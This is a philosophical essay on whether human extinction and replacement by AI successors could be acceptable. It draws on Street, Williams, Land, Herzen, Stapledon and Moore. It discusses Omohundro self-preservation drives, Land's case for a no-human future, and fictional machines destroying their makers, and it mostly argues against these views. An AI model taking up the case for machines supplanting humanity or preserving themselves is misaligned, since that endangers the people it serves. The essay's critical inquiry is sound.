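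Even if there is a standard of value independent of human judgement, humans have only their own judgements to tell them what it is, and Street thinks this is fatal to realism, the view that such a standard exists. She starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. One would expect these judgements from the descendants of creatures that survived and reproduced. There is no society where most people think kindness should be repaid with harm, although the idea is not contradictory. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

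In Street's account, selection worked on older, wordless inclinations, which later influenced people's beliefs. She doesn't claim that genes dictate opinions. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's offspring, and women might not hold it against them.

A realist has to explain how this history is related to the moral facts. If there is no relation, evolution shaped human values without regard to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Careful thought can't reliably correct the errors if most value judgements are also mistaken, because people can test a value judgement only against other value judgements.

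If there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street argues that this is a poor scientific hypothesis because moral facts add nothing to the explanation. Believing that one should help a helper leads to useful behaviour whether or not the belief is true, just as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Antirealists avoid this difficulty because they hold that values depend on people's attitudes.

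Some realists accept the challenge on Street's terms. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral truth all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, relies less on biology. He argues that the realist has an acceptable answer whether a certain normative claim is true or false.

Pain illustrates why evolution gives realists no new reason for scepticism. If pain really is bad, evolution brought people close to the truth by making animals hate what injures them, without anyone having to detect that truth. If pain isn't bad, people are wrong about something so basic that realists should have been sceptics anyway.

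This is a good reply, though it doesn't show which case is actual. People who believe that pain is bad believe it because it seems bad to them. But Street says that all reflection on values has to start from some values, so she can't fairly ask realists to start from none.

Successionists who use Street's argument against human loyalty risk undermining their own case. The argument may suit them because her leading examples of what selection produces are judgements about survival and family, but admiration for intelligence and happiness also has a history. If they reject human values because of where those values came from, they have none left with which to recommend machines.

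The same problem arises for the machines' values. If developers train machines to please customers, or if the machines that copy themselves most come to outnumber the rest, what shapes their values will have no obvious connection to moral truth either. Machines with a separate origin would provide stronger evidence for some human values if they arrived at them on their own, but machines that learned from human writing don't provide that evidence.

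### Important to whom

In *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, Williams argued that people who feel human life is insignificant on a cosmic scale are confused. They think human activities fail some test of importance to the universe, but there is no such test. He thought human life could matter or fail to matter only from a human point of view, unless people one day met other creatures whose view of them they could respect.

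On Williams's account, favouring humans may mean only that they are more important *to us*, which is hardly surprising. It doesn't imply that they are more important in an absolute sense. He was also unconvinced that it is simply better for culture and intelligence to flourish. Insects are among the most spectacular things evolution has produced, and if one kind of animal were better than the rest, it isn't clear why it should be humans. He thought people are right to favour culture, but that doing so is itself part of the human outlook.

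Williams imagined benevolent and reasonable aliens, much better than humans at running peaceful societies, who offer to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and as many of their cultural peculiarities as necessary. He asked whether opponents of speciesism would want humanity to join the aliens on principle. Anyone who resisted would be appealing to loyalty to their own species, which he considered an ethical idea that people already have. Whether that loyalty could justify refusing a better successor is a separate question.

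Realists can reply that Williams is attacking a figure of speech. Sidgwick qualified "the point of view of the universe" with "if I may say so", which suggests that he didn't mean it literally. Seven is a prime number regardless of anyone's point of view, and if torture is bad, that needn't depend on a point of view either.

A set of lecture notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raises an objection that doesn't depend on realism. People who deny that humans are more important than other creatures also judge from a human point of view. A person could therefore judge a future of joyful machines to be better than the present by her own human values. Williams's argument doesn't require the human column of the table to read 10 and 4, and for some people it might read 10 and 14.

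Christopher Grau defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* against several other complaints, most of them from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. One is that species membership is arbitrary. Another is that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, the view that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. Internalism matters a lot for succession, because if it is false, people could have good reason to welcome a successor that doesn't appeal to them at all.

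### Intelligence as the yardstick

Some people hope to find a standard in nature, so that neither humans nor machines have to supply one. The British philosopher Nick Land, a leading figure of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right, thinks intelligence is what matters. According to Vincent Lê's Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), Land's changing positions all come from a wish to cure people of the vanity of thinking reality revolves around them. Effective accelerationists say machines will serve people, whereas Land looks forward to a future without people. In a passage quoted by Science and Culture Today, Lê writes that Land is committed to "an absolute — if inhuman — knowing of the real" and not to making humanity better off.

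Land opposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents could have almost any goal. A brilliant machine might then want only car parks. Land points out that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself, gather resources, and become more efficient and creative. These are called the Omohundro drives, after Steve Omohundro, who described them. In a blog post quoted by Pollack in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and that nature has never produced a final value except by letting a useful one grow out of proportion. *Artificial Will*, a book chapter that draws on Nietzsche, argues similarly that since every end requires means, acquiring means is the true end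 of intelligence.

This doesn't follow. Everyone who goes to Venice needs money for the journey, but having money isn't the purpose of going. Land's remark about nature also counts against his argument. Perhaps parents came to love their children because it helped genes survive, and then came to value that love for its own sake. In that case, nature has produced a final value that isn't one of the drives. Pollack adds that if nature contains no higher purpose, people are free to pick their own goals, such as loving their neighbours. Land dismisses such human priorities as "monkey business", and Pollack replies that he sides with the humans.

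Land makes a better argument in another post, "Will-to-Think". He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks Gandhi should take it, because people trust nothing more than intelligence to guide them to the right thing. He is right that people who doubt their values can't do much except think harder. But Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, or think about the risk for a few years first. And people can rely on intelligence to work out what is right without making intelligence itself the goal.

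Prizing knowledge above comfort and even survival is also an old human ideal, particularly among philosophers, so Land's standard is less inhuman than it looks. Other people suggest complexity as the standard, but that is harder to defend. On one common mathematical definition, the complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that would print it. By that measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of *Hamlet*. People could adjust the definition until *Hamlet* scored higher, but then they would be using their own sense of what is worth having.

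### Whether everyone would come to agree

Nobody would have to choose between standards if all intelligent beings eventually came to share one. Forethought doubts that this will happen. In its essay, it argues that even under reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to know what is good and be moved to promote it, whether or not realism is true.

If realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, because there is something to discover. But the truth might well strike them as weird or even alien. If moral beliefs motivate people by their nature, some would rather not learn the truth, much as people avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, people could learn the truth and carry on as before.

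If realism is false, a view can be correct only relative to somebody's preferences, or to the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. People start with different preferences and would reflect in different ways. Even two people who wanted as much pleasure as possible could disagree about which experiences are best, and about which brains or computers would produce them most efficiently, so with advanced technology they might want to build completely different worlds.

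Most people today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought gives this agreement little weight because these things help with almost any goal, so people can agree on them now and still want very different things in the end. Its essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

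Pressure can also produce agreement. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If AI companies reward machines for agreeing with people, their agreement won't be much evidence that people were right.

Forethought's pessimism depends partly on its view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If many futures would be nearly as good as the best one, rough agreement could be enough, and machines trained on human writing might reach it. But if realism is false, even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the shared values were correct in any sense beyond being agreed on.

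Trade between groups that go on disagreeing is more promising, according to the essay. In one example, most people have ordinary values and turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia, while a smaller group that wants the greatest total happiness gets all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups end up with almost everything they want. Similarly, a future that humans and machines share might score 9 by human values and 11 by machine values, with each side giving up only one point compared with having its own way. But humans would have to survive to keep their share, so extinction rules out this kind of trade.

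## The comparison of a species with a dance or a flower

People who agreed on a standard would still have to decide what to apply it to. They could judge human history by how it ends, as they might judge a mountain rescue by whether the climbers survived, or they could judge all of it, including the parts that led nowhere. Herder took the second view, writing that each age has its centre of happiness within itself. About seventy years later, Alexander Herzen, a Muscovite who left Russia in 1847 and spent the rest of his life abroad writing against the tsar's government, expressed this view in images that people still use.

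### The conversation on the ship

Herzen's *From the Other Shore*, published in Portuguese as *Da Outra Margem* (Herzen, 2020), is a book of dialogues and essays about the failed revolutions of 1848. In the first dialogue, the younger of two men talking on a ship's deck complains that every civilisation opens like a splendid flower and dies without leaving seed. He asks what all the effort is for if people must always start again in the ruins.

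The older man replies that it is a great mistake to look at the end of a thing and not at the thing itself. He says that a flower, whose scent will soon be gone, is of no use to the plant, yet nobody blames nature for making roses less durable than flint. He then asks what the purpose of a song is, and says that a listener who waits for some further result will find that the singer has stopped, and will be sorry he didn't listen.

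In another passage, Herzen applies the thought to children. He says a child's purpose is to play and be a child, though people suppose it is to grow up because that is what children go on to do. If the last stage of a process were always its purpose, the purpose of every life would be death. This is a good argument against anyone who calls machines the point of human history merely because they will come after it, but not against someone who has another reason for thinking the later stage better. For example, parents who enjoy their four-year-old for her own sake would still be horrified if she stayed four forever.

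Herzen's speaker also denies that history follows a script. Parthé (2014), in *Vivos voco*, translates his words as "there is no libretto" and notes that Herzen went to the opera wherever he lived. If humanity were heading for a fixed result, the speaker says, there would be only logic and no history. The lack of a script gives people more to do, because what happens next depends partly on them. In an essay on the reformer Robert Owen, finished in 1860, Herzen described history as an improvisation to which anyone can add a line of verse.

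Herzen probably came to these views before the revolutions of 1848 failed, not as consolation afterward. His preface says that he wrote the articles in 1848 and 1849, but his English translator, Moura Budberg, dated the conversation on the ship to 1847, and Parthé also puts it before the revolutions. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, in an essay for The New York Review of Books, likewise argued that Herzen had his doubts before the revolutions failed.

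### The distant goal

The older man mainly objects to sacrificing living people to a distant goal. He asks whom people are working for if progress is the goal, and compares progress to Moloch, a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. The workers get only a promise that life on earth will be lovely after they die. He asks whether people alive today should serve as caryatids, the stone women who hold up the porches of Greek temples, supporting a floor on which others will one day dance. In the translation quoted in *revolutionaries readily sacrifice* (2014), an infinitely remote end is "not an end, but, if you like, a trap". A real end has to be closer, such as the labourer's wage or pleasure in the work.

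The trap is like a family fortune that each heir saves for the next. Just as the fortune does no good unless some generation spends it, history is worth nothing unless somebody lives a life that is good for its own sake. A successionist can say that the machines will live such lives. But if a machine's life can be good without leading to anything further, a human life can too, and the successionist has to explain why lives start to count only at the end.

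Berlin treated the attack on sacrifice as the book's main theme. In an introduction that The New York Review of Books printed in 1979, he wrote that Herzen saw Progress, Equality and Humanity as new names for old gods, in whose honour people commit what they would normally call crimes. In Berlin's account, Herzen objects most to people who defend the certain slaughter of thousands today by promising millions a happiness that may never come.

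Uncertainty alone isn't enough to support this objection. If killing 1,000 people gave a one in 500 chance of making a million people happy, someone who only compared numbers would expect 2,000 happy people for 1,000 deaths and accept the trade. To reject it, one must also think that living people aren't material for others to use up. Berlin found this idea in Herzen too. It counts against any plan to sacrifice people now alive for a glorious machine future, but less against the quiet ending, in which nobody sacrifices anybody.

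*The Invisible Future* (2025), an essay on a personal blog, argues that Berlin read his own opinions into the book. The speaker who refuses to turn people into caryatids also predicts, with some relish, a revolution that will bury the good and the bad together like the inhabitants of Pompeii. Asked about the losses, he replies that every phase of history is "an aim achieved, not a means", and that the Roman patricians gained little from conversion to Christianity. The essay takes him to mean that each civilisation should perish without anyone mourning it.

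It is hard to say which view was Herzen's. Togawa, in *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, a Japanese study of the book, warns against simply taking the older man for Herzen. When Dostoevsky praised Herzen for giving his opponent in the dialogue such good arguments, Herzen answered that this was the whole point. In the preface, addressed to his son, he even describes modern man as building a bridge for the unknown people of the future to cross, which is much like holding up a floor for them to dance on.

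The blog essay shows that someone can believe every age is an end in itself and still watch calmly as one collapses, but the calm doesn't come from the belief. In the passage it quotes, the speaker says that each phase has its own good, which perishes with it, so the end of a phase is a loss. He needs another reason to accept that loss, and Herzen had one, because he thought the educated few owed their pleasant lives to the misery of everyone else. In the essay on Herzen's life, Berlin says that Herzen thought the fall of this civilisation might be justified but still dreaded it.

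A successionist who wanted to use this reason would have to show that humanity as a whole lives by harming others. Farm animals are the obvious victims. But nobody has given much reason to think that machines would treat them better, and people could stop mistreating them without going extinct.

### Brief music

Olaf Stapledon, an English novelist and philosopher, applied the comparison to the end of the species. His *Last and First Men* (1930) tells the history of eighteen human species over two billion years. The last of them lives on Neptune and is about to die because the Sun has become too violent. Its youngest member consoles the rest. He says that humanity won't become the flower of all things, as it had hoped, but that it has been beautiful, and that they can still make "a fair conclusion to this brief music that is man".

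He thinks this beauty will remain part of the universe after everyone is dead, which assumes that beauty can exist with nobody to see it. He is also speaking to people who can't be saved. A doctor can rightly tell a dying man that he has had a good life, but the same words would be sinister from someone smothering him. If people can still prevent their extinction, the beauty of what they have done so far is no reason to accept it. Stapledon's characters don't treat it as one either, and while they can still work, they try to scatter the seeds of new life among the stars, though they know their chance of success is tiny.

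### Strolling and building

Philosophers can describe more exactly what the song and the flower are supposed to have in common. Aristotle observed in the *Metaphysics* that a person looking at something has already seen it, whereas a person building a house has not yet built it. Philosophers now call building telic, from the Greek *telos*, an end, because it aims at an end point that completes it. Looking has no such end point, so it is atelic. Walking home is telic and strolling is atelic, but the same steps can belong to both, since a woman on her way home may also be out for a walk.

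In *Midlife* (2017), the philosopher Kieran Setiya uses the distinction between telic and atelic activities to explain why successful people can feel empty. Someone who cares only about telic activities, such as writing a book, lacks what he wants until he succeeds, and then he loses what gave his days a purpose and needs another project. Setiya advises caring about atelic activities too, such as thinking about philosophy, because a person can do them fully now and never uses them up.

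Herzen's claim that history has no libretto can then mean that human history is atelic. Particular people have goals and sometimes reach them, as doctors did when they eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, but no event would complete human history the way a roof completes a house. If that is right, the arrival of machines can't complete it either, and humanity differs from a bootloader in having no job to finish.

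Stopping an atelic activity can still lose value. Suppose a house takes five years to build and is worth 50 when finished and nothing before, while each year of strolling is worth 10. Ending the strolling a year early would then lose 10.

| | Worth after 3 years | Worth after 5 years | Lost by stopping after 3 years | Lost by stopping after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
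| Strolling | 30 | 50 | 20 | 10 for each further year |

The stroller who has to stop after three years keeps the 30 he has already had, while the builder has nothing, so in this respect the stroller is better off. But the builder eventually reaches a day when he can stop without losing anything, whereas the stroller always loses something by stopping, as long as he could have enjoyed another year. So if human history is like a stroll, its end can't make its past worthless, but something would be lost whenever it ended.

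In "Against Seizing the Day", the philosopher Antti Kauppinen objects to Setiya's advice. He argues that people find their lives meaningful when they have good reason for feelings such as enthusiasm and fulfilment, and that activities which are complete at every moment don't give them enough reason. These feelings suit projects that make progress toward a goal. A scientist whose malaria vaccine fails after thirty years of work won't be consoled by hearing that the work was always interesting, because she also wanted fewer children to die.

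Setiya can reply that he never told anyone to give up projects, only to stop putting all the value of life in them. Still, Kauppinen's objection seems right about a good deal of history. People who fought slavery or mapped the human genome were trying to reach a goal. The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen has argued that leaving such projects unfinished would be a distinct reason to regret human extinction. The comparison with a song therefore fits only some of what people do.

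But an activity can have a goal and be valuable for something other than reaching it. In "Games and the Good" (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka uses golf as an example. To play golf, a person has to try to get the ball into the hole, but a ball in a hole is worth nothing. The value is in doing something difficult well. Hurka contrasts this view with Aristotle's, that an activity aimed at something beyond itself must get its value from that goal. Some human efforts may be like golf. Generations of philosophers have tried to prove that the external world exists, and their attempts might have been worth making even if nobody needed the proof. The vaccine is different, because the scientist's success matters to the children.

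### Doing it well

In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this kind of value performance value. It is the value of doing something well, apart from anything left over, and he distinguished it from the value of a product. He thought the worth of a life well lived is performance value, and compared it to "the value of a brilliant dance or dive when the memories have faded".

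A woman who brought up three children alone in Lisbon in 1755, the year of the great earthquake, may have done it superbly. How well she did it doesn't depend on whether one of her descendants designs a computer or the family dies out. This is the best support for the idea that people's lives can be worth something regardless of what comes after them.

It is much harder to apply Dworkin's idea to a whole species. He was writing about people, who each have a life to lead and can rise to the challenge or fail, and a species doesn't have a life to lead in that sense. Groups can perform together, as an orchestra does, or as the thousands of vaccinators who worked against smallpox did, but their members know roughly what they are trying to do. Humanity as a whole mostly hasn't been trying to do anything. In Paris in June 1848, for example, the troops of the new republic killed about 1,500 rebellious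 workers in four days, by the count in the Portuguese edition of Herzen. Some of the workers and soldiers fought bravely, but the two sides weren't giving a performance together.

Performances can also be bad. A dive that ends in a dreadful splash is a bad dive, and a life full of cruelty isn't made good by being an end in itself. So someone who accepts Dworkin's idea still has to look at what people actually did, including how they ended. If humanity died out because a few engineers were in a hurry and skipped the safety tests, people would have done one of their last acts badly. Stapledon's characters perform much better, because they face a dying sun with good humour.

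### What the flower is for

The flower and the dance have so far served much the same purpose in this comparison, but they differ in who makes them. Dancers intend to dance and usually know the steps, while a flower grows without knowing it, and nobody intends it unless God does.

Human history falls between a dance and a flower. People acted deliberately in almost all of it, but hardly any of them intended the history that followed. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that institutions can result from human action without anyone having designed them. Herzen, in Parthé's translation, called man at once the boat, the wave and the pilot. History is therefore more like a dance in which everybody improvises and most dancers can't see the others. Unlike a flower, people are responsible for their own actions, can try to agree on what to do next, and can decide against letting machines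 take their place.

Herzen's older man was wrong to think the flower useless to the plant. In 1793 the German schoolmaster Christian Konrad Sprengel had already shown that a flower's colour and scent attract insects, which carry pollen and so help the plant make seed. A successionist could therefore say that humanity is like a flower because its function is to make seed, and that machines are the seed.

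This misses what people value in flowers. Gardeners have bred roses with so many petals in place of stamens that some set little or no seed, and nobody considers these roses failures. A flower's function explains why flowers exist, but it doesn't determine what people should love about them or give anyone a reason to remove the petals early so that the seed can ripen.

The human species probably doesn't have the function of producing machines in the way that flowers have the function of producing seed. Flowers have that function because plants with effective flowers left more descendants, which inherited those flowers. No such selection has happened among species that build machines, since there has been only one and it hasn't yet had a successor. If machines come out of human history, that alone won't show that producing them was humanity's function, since rust also comes from bicycles and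 producing it isn't their function.

A dance or a flower doesn't get better merely by going on. A rose usually looks best between budding and wilting, and the best bars of a waltz need not come at the end. The writer Alan Watts liked to say that if the end were the point of a piece of music, the best conductors would be those who played fastest. Someone who values human history in this way can't rank machines above humans just because they come later. Nor does the comparison support the view that a machine civilisation must be a decline, since an earlier stage isn't better just for being earlier.

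### When somebody stops the music

Dancers who stop at the end of a waltz have missed nothing. They might also stop halfway through because their feet hurt, or because someone turns off the music. If someone turns off the music, they can reasonably complain, even though a dance doesn't lead anywhere. They wanted the rest of the dance, which was worth having precisely because it had no goal.

If history has no script, it has no set ending, so it is hard to argue that humanity has finished its dance and should now stop. Stapledon's people speak of a conclusion only because the Sun will end their history, and they would have been glad of another billion years.

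The older man on the ship has a more cheerful view of interruptions. When his companion asks whether the game of rising and falling civilisations is worth it, he says of course it is, especially for someone who isn't paying. Not every game gets played to the end, and he thinks games would be unbearably monotonous if they all did. A reader of history can perhaps look at the fall of Rome this way, but in human extinction the people whose game stops are the ones who bear the loss.

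If humanity ends quietly, it is like a dance that ends because each couple chooses to leave for its own reasons. No one has wronged the dancers, so there is no one to blame for stopping the music. Something may still be lost. If another century of human life would have been good, its absence is a loss, however gentle the end. Someone might think a century of machines would more than make up for it, but that is a judgement about the machines, and the fact that dances end doesn't support it.

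The comparison with a flower is misleading because a flower can't mind being picked. Someone who picks a poppy at noon deprives only the bees and the passers-by, who lose an afternoon of it. People are moral patients who want to see their friends again and their children grow up, and it is wrong to kill them for reasons that have nothing to do with beauty. Anyone who uses the flower to make extinction seem natural and rather lovely has left those reasons out. Herzen himself didn't share the taste for noble endings. In a later essay in the book, quoted in *The Invisible Future*, he wrote that dying for one's country isn't the summit of human happiness and that it would be much better if both the person and the country survived.

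The value of a dance also doesn't determine who may use the floor. Suppose a clumsy but happy couple is dancing in a ballroom when a better couple arrives. The newcomers' talent makes their dance worth watching, but it doesn't entitle them to push the others off. The clumsy couple's enjoyment doesn't entitle them to keep the floor forever either. It would matter who was there first, whether the two couples could share, and who owns the ballroom.

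Stapledon's novel has both kinds of newcomer. His third human species builds giant brains, which become the fourth species and destroy their makers. The brains eventually find that they can't work out what is worth having by intellect alone, so they design a fifth species with bodies and feelings, which destroys them. Stapledon counts all of these species as man and as parts of one piece of music. A successionist may want to count machines in the same way, as the next theme in the same piece. But the members of the third species still died, even though their killers continued the music.

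When the Moon threatens to fall on the Earth, the fifth species moves to Venus, where it finds intelligent creatures living in the sea and wipes them out. It does this to survive, but the killing still troubles it for ages. Machines that could settle the moons of Jupiter couldn't claim that they had to kill to survive.

Herzen's idea also weakens the hope that a splendid successor would make up for everything. If the good in a life doesn't depend on what comes after, the bad in it doesn't either. France later became a stable republic in which workers could vote and strike, but this did nothing for the workers who died in Paris in June 1848. Likewise, if a machine civilisation came about by killing people, those people would be no better off even if it were as wonderful as its admirers hope.

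## Whether the history of a species can have aesthetic value

People who compare human history with a dance or a flower usually mean, among other things, that it is beautiful. This is a claim about aesthetic value, the value a thing has as an object of appreciation, for instance for its beauty or form. Aesthetic value differs from performance value, which a dancer can achieve without an audience, and also from moral value and welfare, which is how well someone's life goes for them. Caravaggio's paintings have great aesthetic value. He also killed a man in Rome in 1606, which was morally wrong, and spent most of his remaining four years on the run, which was bad for his welfare. The wrongness of the killing and the aesthetic value of the paintings do not affect each other.

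A history's aesthetic value can likewise differ from how good it is for the people in it. A century of peace, good health care and kind neighbours would be excellent to live through but might be very dull to read about.

### Looking at 300,000 years

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic*, the prevailing view is that things have aesthetic value because of what people can see, hear, taste, smell or touch in them. History is a poor candidate by that test, since an event such as the fall of Rome has no appearance or smell as a whole. A person also sees very little of human history, perhaps eighty of our species' roughly 300,000 years, and mostly from one place.

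But novels do badly on the same test. Readers praise a story for its plot as well as for the sound of its sentences, and a plot has no colour or smell either. The philosopher Frank Sibley had a broader idea of perception, which includes feeling the power of a novel even if the senses can't detect what gives it that power. If a plot can be beautiful in this way, a history can be too, because it also consists of connected events.

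In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore describes a man who hears every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but notices none of the melodic and harmonic relations between them, and so misses even the smallest beautiful elements of the piece. People living through history are worse placed to appreciate its beauty, because they experience only a small part of it, whereas a reader can finish a novel.

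Historians do better because they can connect events centuries apart. But written records cover only about 5,000 years, less than 2 percent of our species' history, and a history book is a summary. Someone who has read only a summary of *Middlemarch* has no good basis for calling the novel beautiful, and she can't tell how much of the story's shape comes from whoever wrote the summary. Herder had this worry about the histories of his day, which he called novels.

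Judgements about the beauty of human history are unreliable, but that history may still be beautiful. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley held that a thing has aesthetic value through its capacity to please someone who experiences it "correctly and completely". A thing can have this capacity even if nobody ever experiences it, just as sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. It remains unclear whether beauty that nobody experiences is worth anything.

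### Two worlds that nobody will see

In a passage that Moore quotes in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Sidgwick grants that a man may devote himself to making beautiful things without a thought for who will look at them. But he thought nobody would find it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. When people call beauty objective, he wrote, they mean that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from any mind.

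Moore replied that he did think it rational to aim at producing beauty that no one would ever see. He asked readers to imagine a world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and then the ugliest world possible, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that people would have a duty to produce it if they could do nothing more useful. This one extreme case was enough for his argument, because if unseen beauty is better than unseen ugliness even there, then not everything worth aiming at is a feature of human life.

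Many readers will share Moore's preference, but it is hard to know what causes it. Anyone who pictures the two worlds imagines seeing them. Filth disgusts people largely because it smells and makes them ill, but in a world where nothing can smell it or get ill from it, filth is an arrangement of molecules like any other. The preference also requires no sacrifice. If choosing the beautiful world gave somebody a headache for a week, many people who agreed with Moore would probably choose the filthy one.

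Moore retreated later in the same book, writing that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. In *Ethics* (1912) he held that every intrinsic good contains some consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) interprets this as an implicit denial that beauty has any value on its own, which puts him in agreement with Sidgwick.

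Some recent philosophers indirectly support the younger Moore by arguing that people enjoy things because those things have aesthetic value, and not the other way round. A careful reader enjoys *Middlemarch* more than *The Da Vinci Code* because *Middlemarch* is the better book, so it must have been better before she opened it. This seems right about books, but it doesn't follow that a book nobody could ever read would be worth having.

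Moore's definition of beauty separates being beautiful from having value. He proposed that a thing is beautiful if it is good in itself to contemplate it with admiration. A mountain that nobody sees can be beautiful, because it would be good for somebody to admire it, but have no value while it goes unseen. Stapledon's last men, dying on Neptune, hear that the beauty of humanity will always be part of the universe. On Moore's definition, that may be true without being any comfort, because humanity's beauty could have no value once nobody is left to admire it.

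### The chain of lights

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, imagines people passing a light from person to person across the land, making a pattern that would delight an observer in space. No such observer will ever look, and the people in the chain get nothing out of it. Knutzen thinks the exercise would be pointless, and that the pattern of human culture over time, however awesome, presumably has no value as a mere pattern either.

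Knutzen raises this as a difficulty for his own view that humanity has unfinished projects worth continuing even if they make nobody better off. He replies that science isn't like the lights, because people organise it around something valuable, share in its achievements and find meaning in taking part. This is a fair defence of science, but it places the value in the work, so it doesn't support the idea that history is valuable for how it would look from far away.

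Knutzen and the younger Moore could both be right, since an unseen pattern might have a little value, but not enough to justify spending an evening in the cold with a lamp. In a real chain of lights, though, someone on a hillside would see the lamps in the valley and might find them lovely. History is more like the real chain, because nobody sees the whole of it but billions of people have seen and admired some part, such as a grandmother's courage or a cathedral that took two centuries to build. Most of the aesthetic value of human history may lie in stretches short enough for somebody to appreciate.

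### Who would be left to admire it

If beauty has value only when someone appreciates it, human history can keep its aesthetic value in two ways after the last human dies.

Past appreciation may be enough to give human history aesthetic value. Monteverdi's opera *L'Arianna* reportedly moved its first audience to tears in Mantua in 1608, and nearly all of the music has since been lost. The loss doesn't make that evening any less good. In the same way, whatever people have admired in human history was worth admiring, and extinction can't change that. But this argument covers only the parts that somebody admired, and no human can admire the whole, because human history isn't complete until the last human is dead. The last person alive could come close, given a good library and the wish to look back.

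Otherwise the successor would have to appreciate humanity's history. Moore thought appreciation required both noticing what is beautiful in a thing and feeling an emotion that suits it, and that neither had much value without the other. Machines that stored every diary and sonata but felt nothing would therefore not appreciate them, and whether machines could do so depends on what kind of minds they have. Moore also thought admiration is worth more when its object is real and the admirer rightly believes so. If machines filled gaps in the record with invented people and believed they had existed, their admiration would be worth less.

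Unless there are aliens, only a successor could ever appreciate human history as a finished work. A successionist could cite this as a reason for humans to make way, but it is only a reason for machines to look after the archives, because wanting to see a history completed doesn't justify ending it.

### Wholes and their parts

Moore needed to explain how unseen beauty and bare consciousness, neither worth much alone, could together be worth so much. He answered in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity.

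Suppose a beautiful valley with nobody in it is worth 1, and being conscious with only a blank wall to look at is also worth 1. The two combined, a person looking at the valley, might be worth 20. Moore would say that the valley and the consciousness are still worth 1 each and that the other 18 comes from their combination. He called this extra value the value of the whole "as a whole", and the total its value "on the whole". Combining things can also reduce their value, as when two good songs play at once.

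*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle. A sceptic could say that Moore has forgotten a part, the person's delight, which is worth 18 by itself. Moore would answer that the same delight in something hideous is worth nothing and may even be bad, so the 18 can't belong to the delight alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way of counting, in which the parts change in value when they come together, so the valley is worth 19 once somebody sees it. Both methods give the same total. If that total can differ from the sum of the parts' separate values, nobody can work out what a history is worth just by adding up the value of its years.

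### Rising and falling

The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a life isn't the sum of the value of its moments. He compares two lives. One starts with deprivation and climbs through setbacks to success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and declines into a miserable old age. Every good or bad moment in one has an equal in the other, but he thinks most people would call the rising life better.

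Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, not simply that good things are better late. He suspects that a politician who knew only that he could have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties would be indifferent. The politician would care whether those years came at "the top of a chute or the top of a ladder". If he wins an election after years of toil, the toil proves to have been a good investment. If he wins the lottery and retires, the toil was superfluous, even if he is just as happy. Ten bad years of marriage likewise mean something different if the marriage becomes happy than if happiness arrives with somebody else.

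Richard Kraut takes the opposite view in a chapter with the same title, *Well-Being and Time*. He adds up the good, subtracts the bad, and counts the story only when it affects what the person experiences. Imagined cases are hard to use as a test between the two views, because nearly everyone enjoys looking back on a struggle that paid off, and Velleman's examples work only if readers manage to leave that pleasure out.

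The same question arises for two histories of four periods each.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Falling | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

Ord's method ranks the rising and falling histories equally. Someone who gives the rising history 3 extra points for its order should also prefer a history of 2, 4, 5 and 7, which totals 18 but scores 21 with the same bonus, to the falling history, which scores 20. They would then prefer a history in which people are worse off by 2 in total.

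Velleman's reasons apply only partly to history. In his rising life, the same person struggles and gets the reward, whereas the people at level 2 die long before anyone reaches level 8. His point does apply when some people finish what others began. Emily Davison, who campaigned for women's right to vote, died in 1913 after stepping in front of the King's horse at the Derby, and some British women got the vote five years later. This couldn't make her life more comfortable, but it made her part of a campaign that succeeded. The peasant with toothache in 1300 wasn't working towards better dentistry, so later dentists didn't vindicate him.

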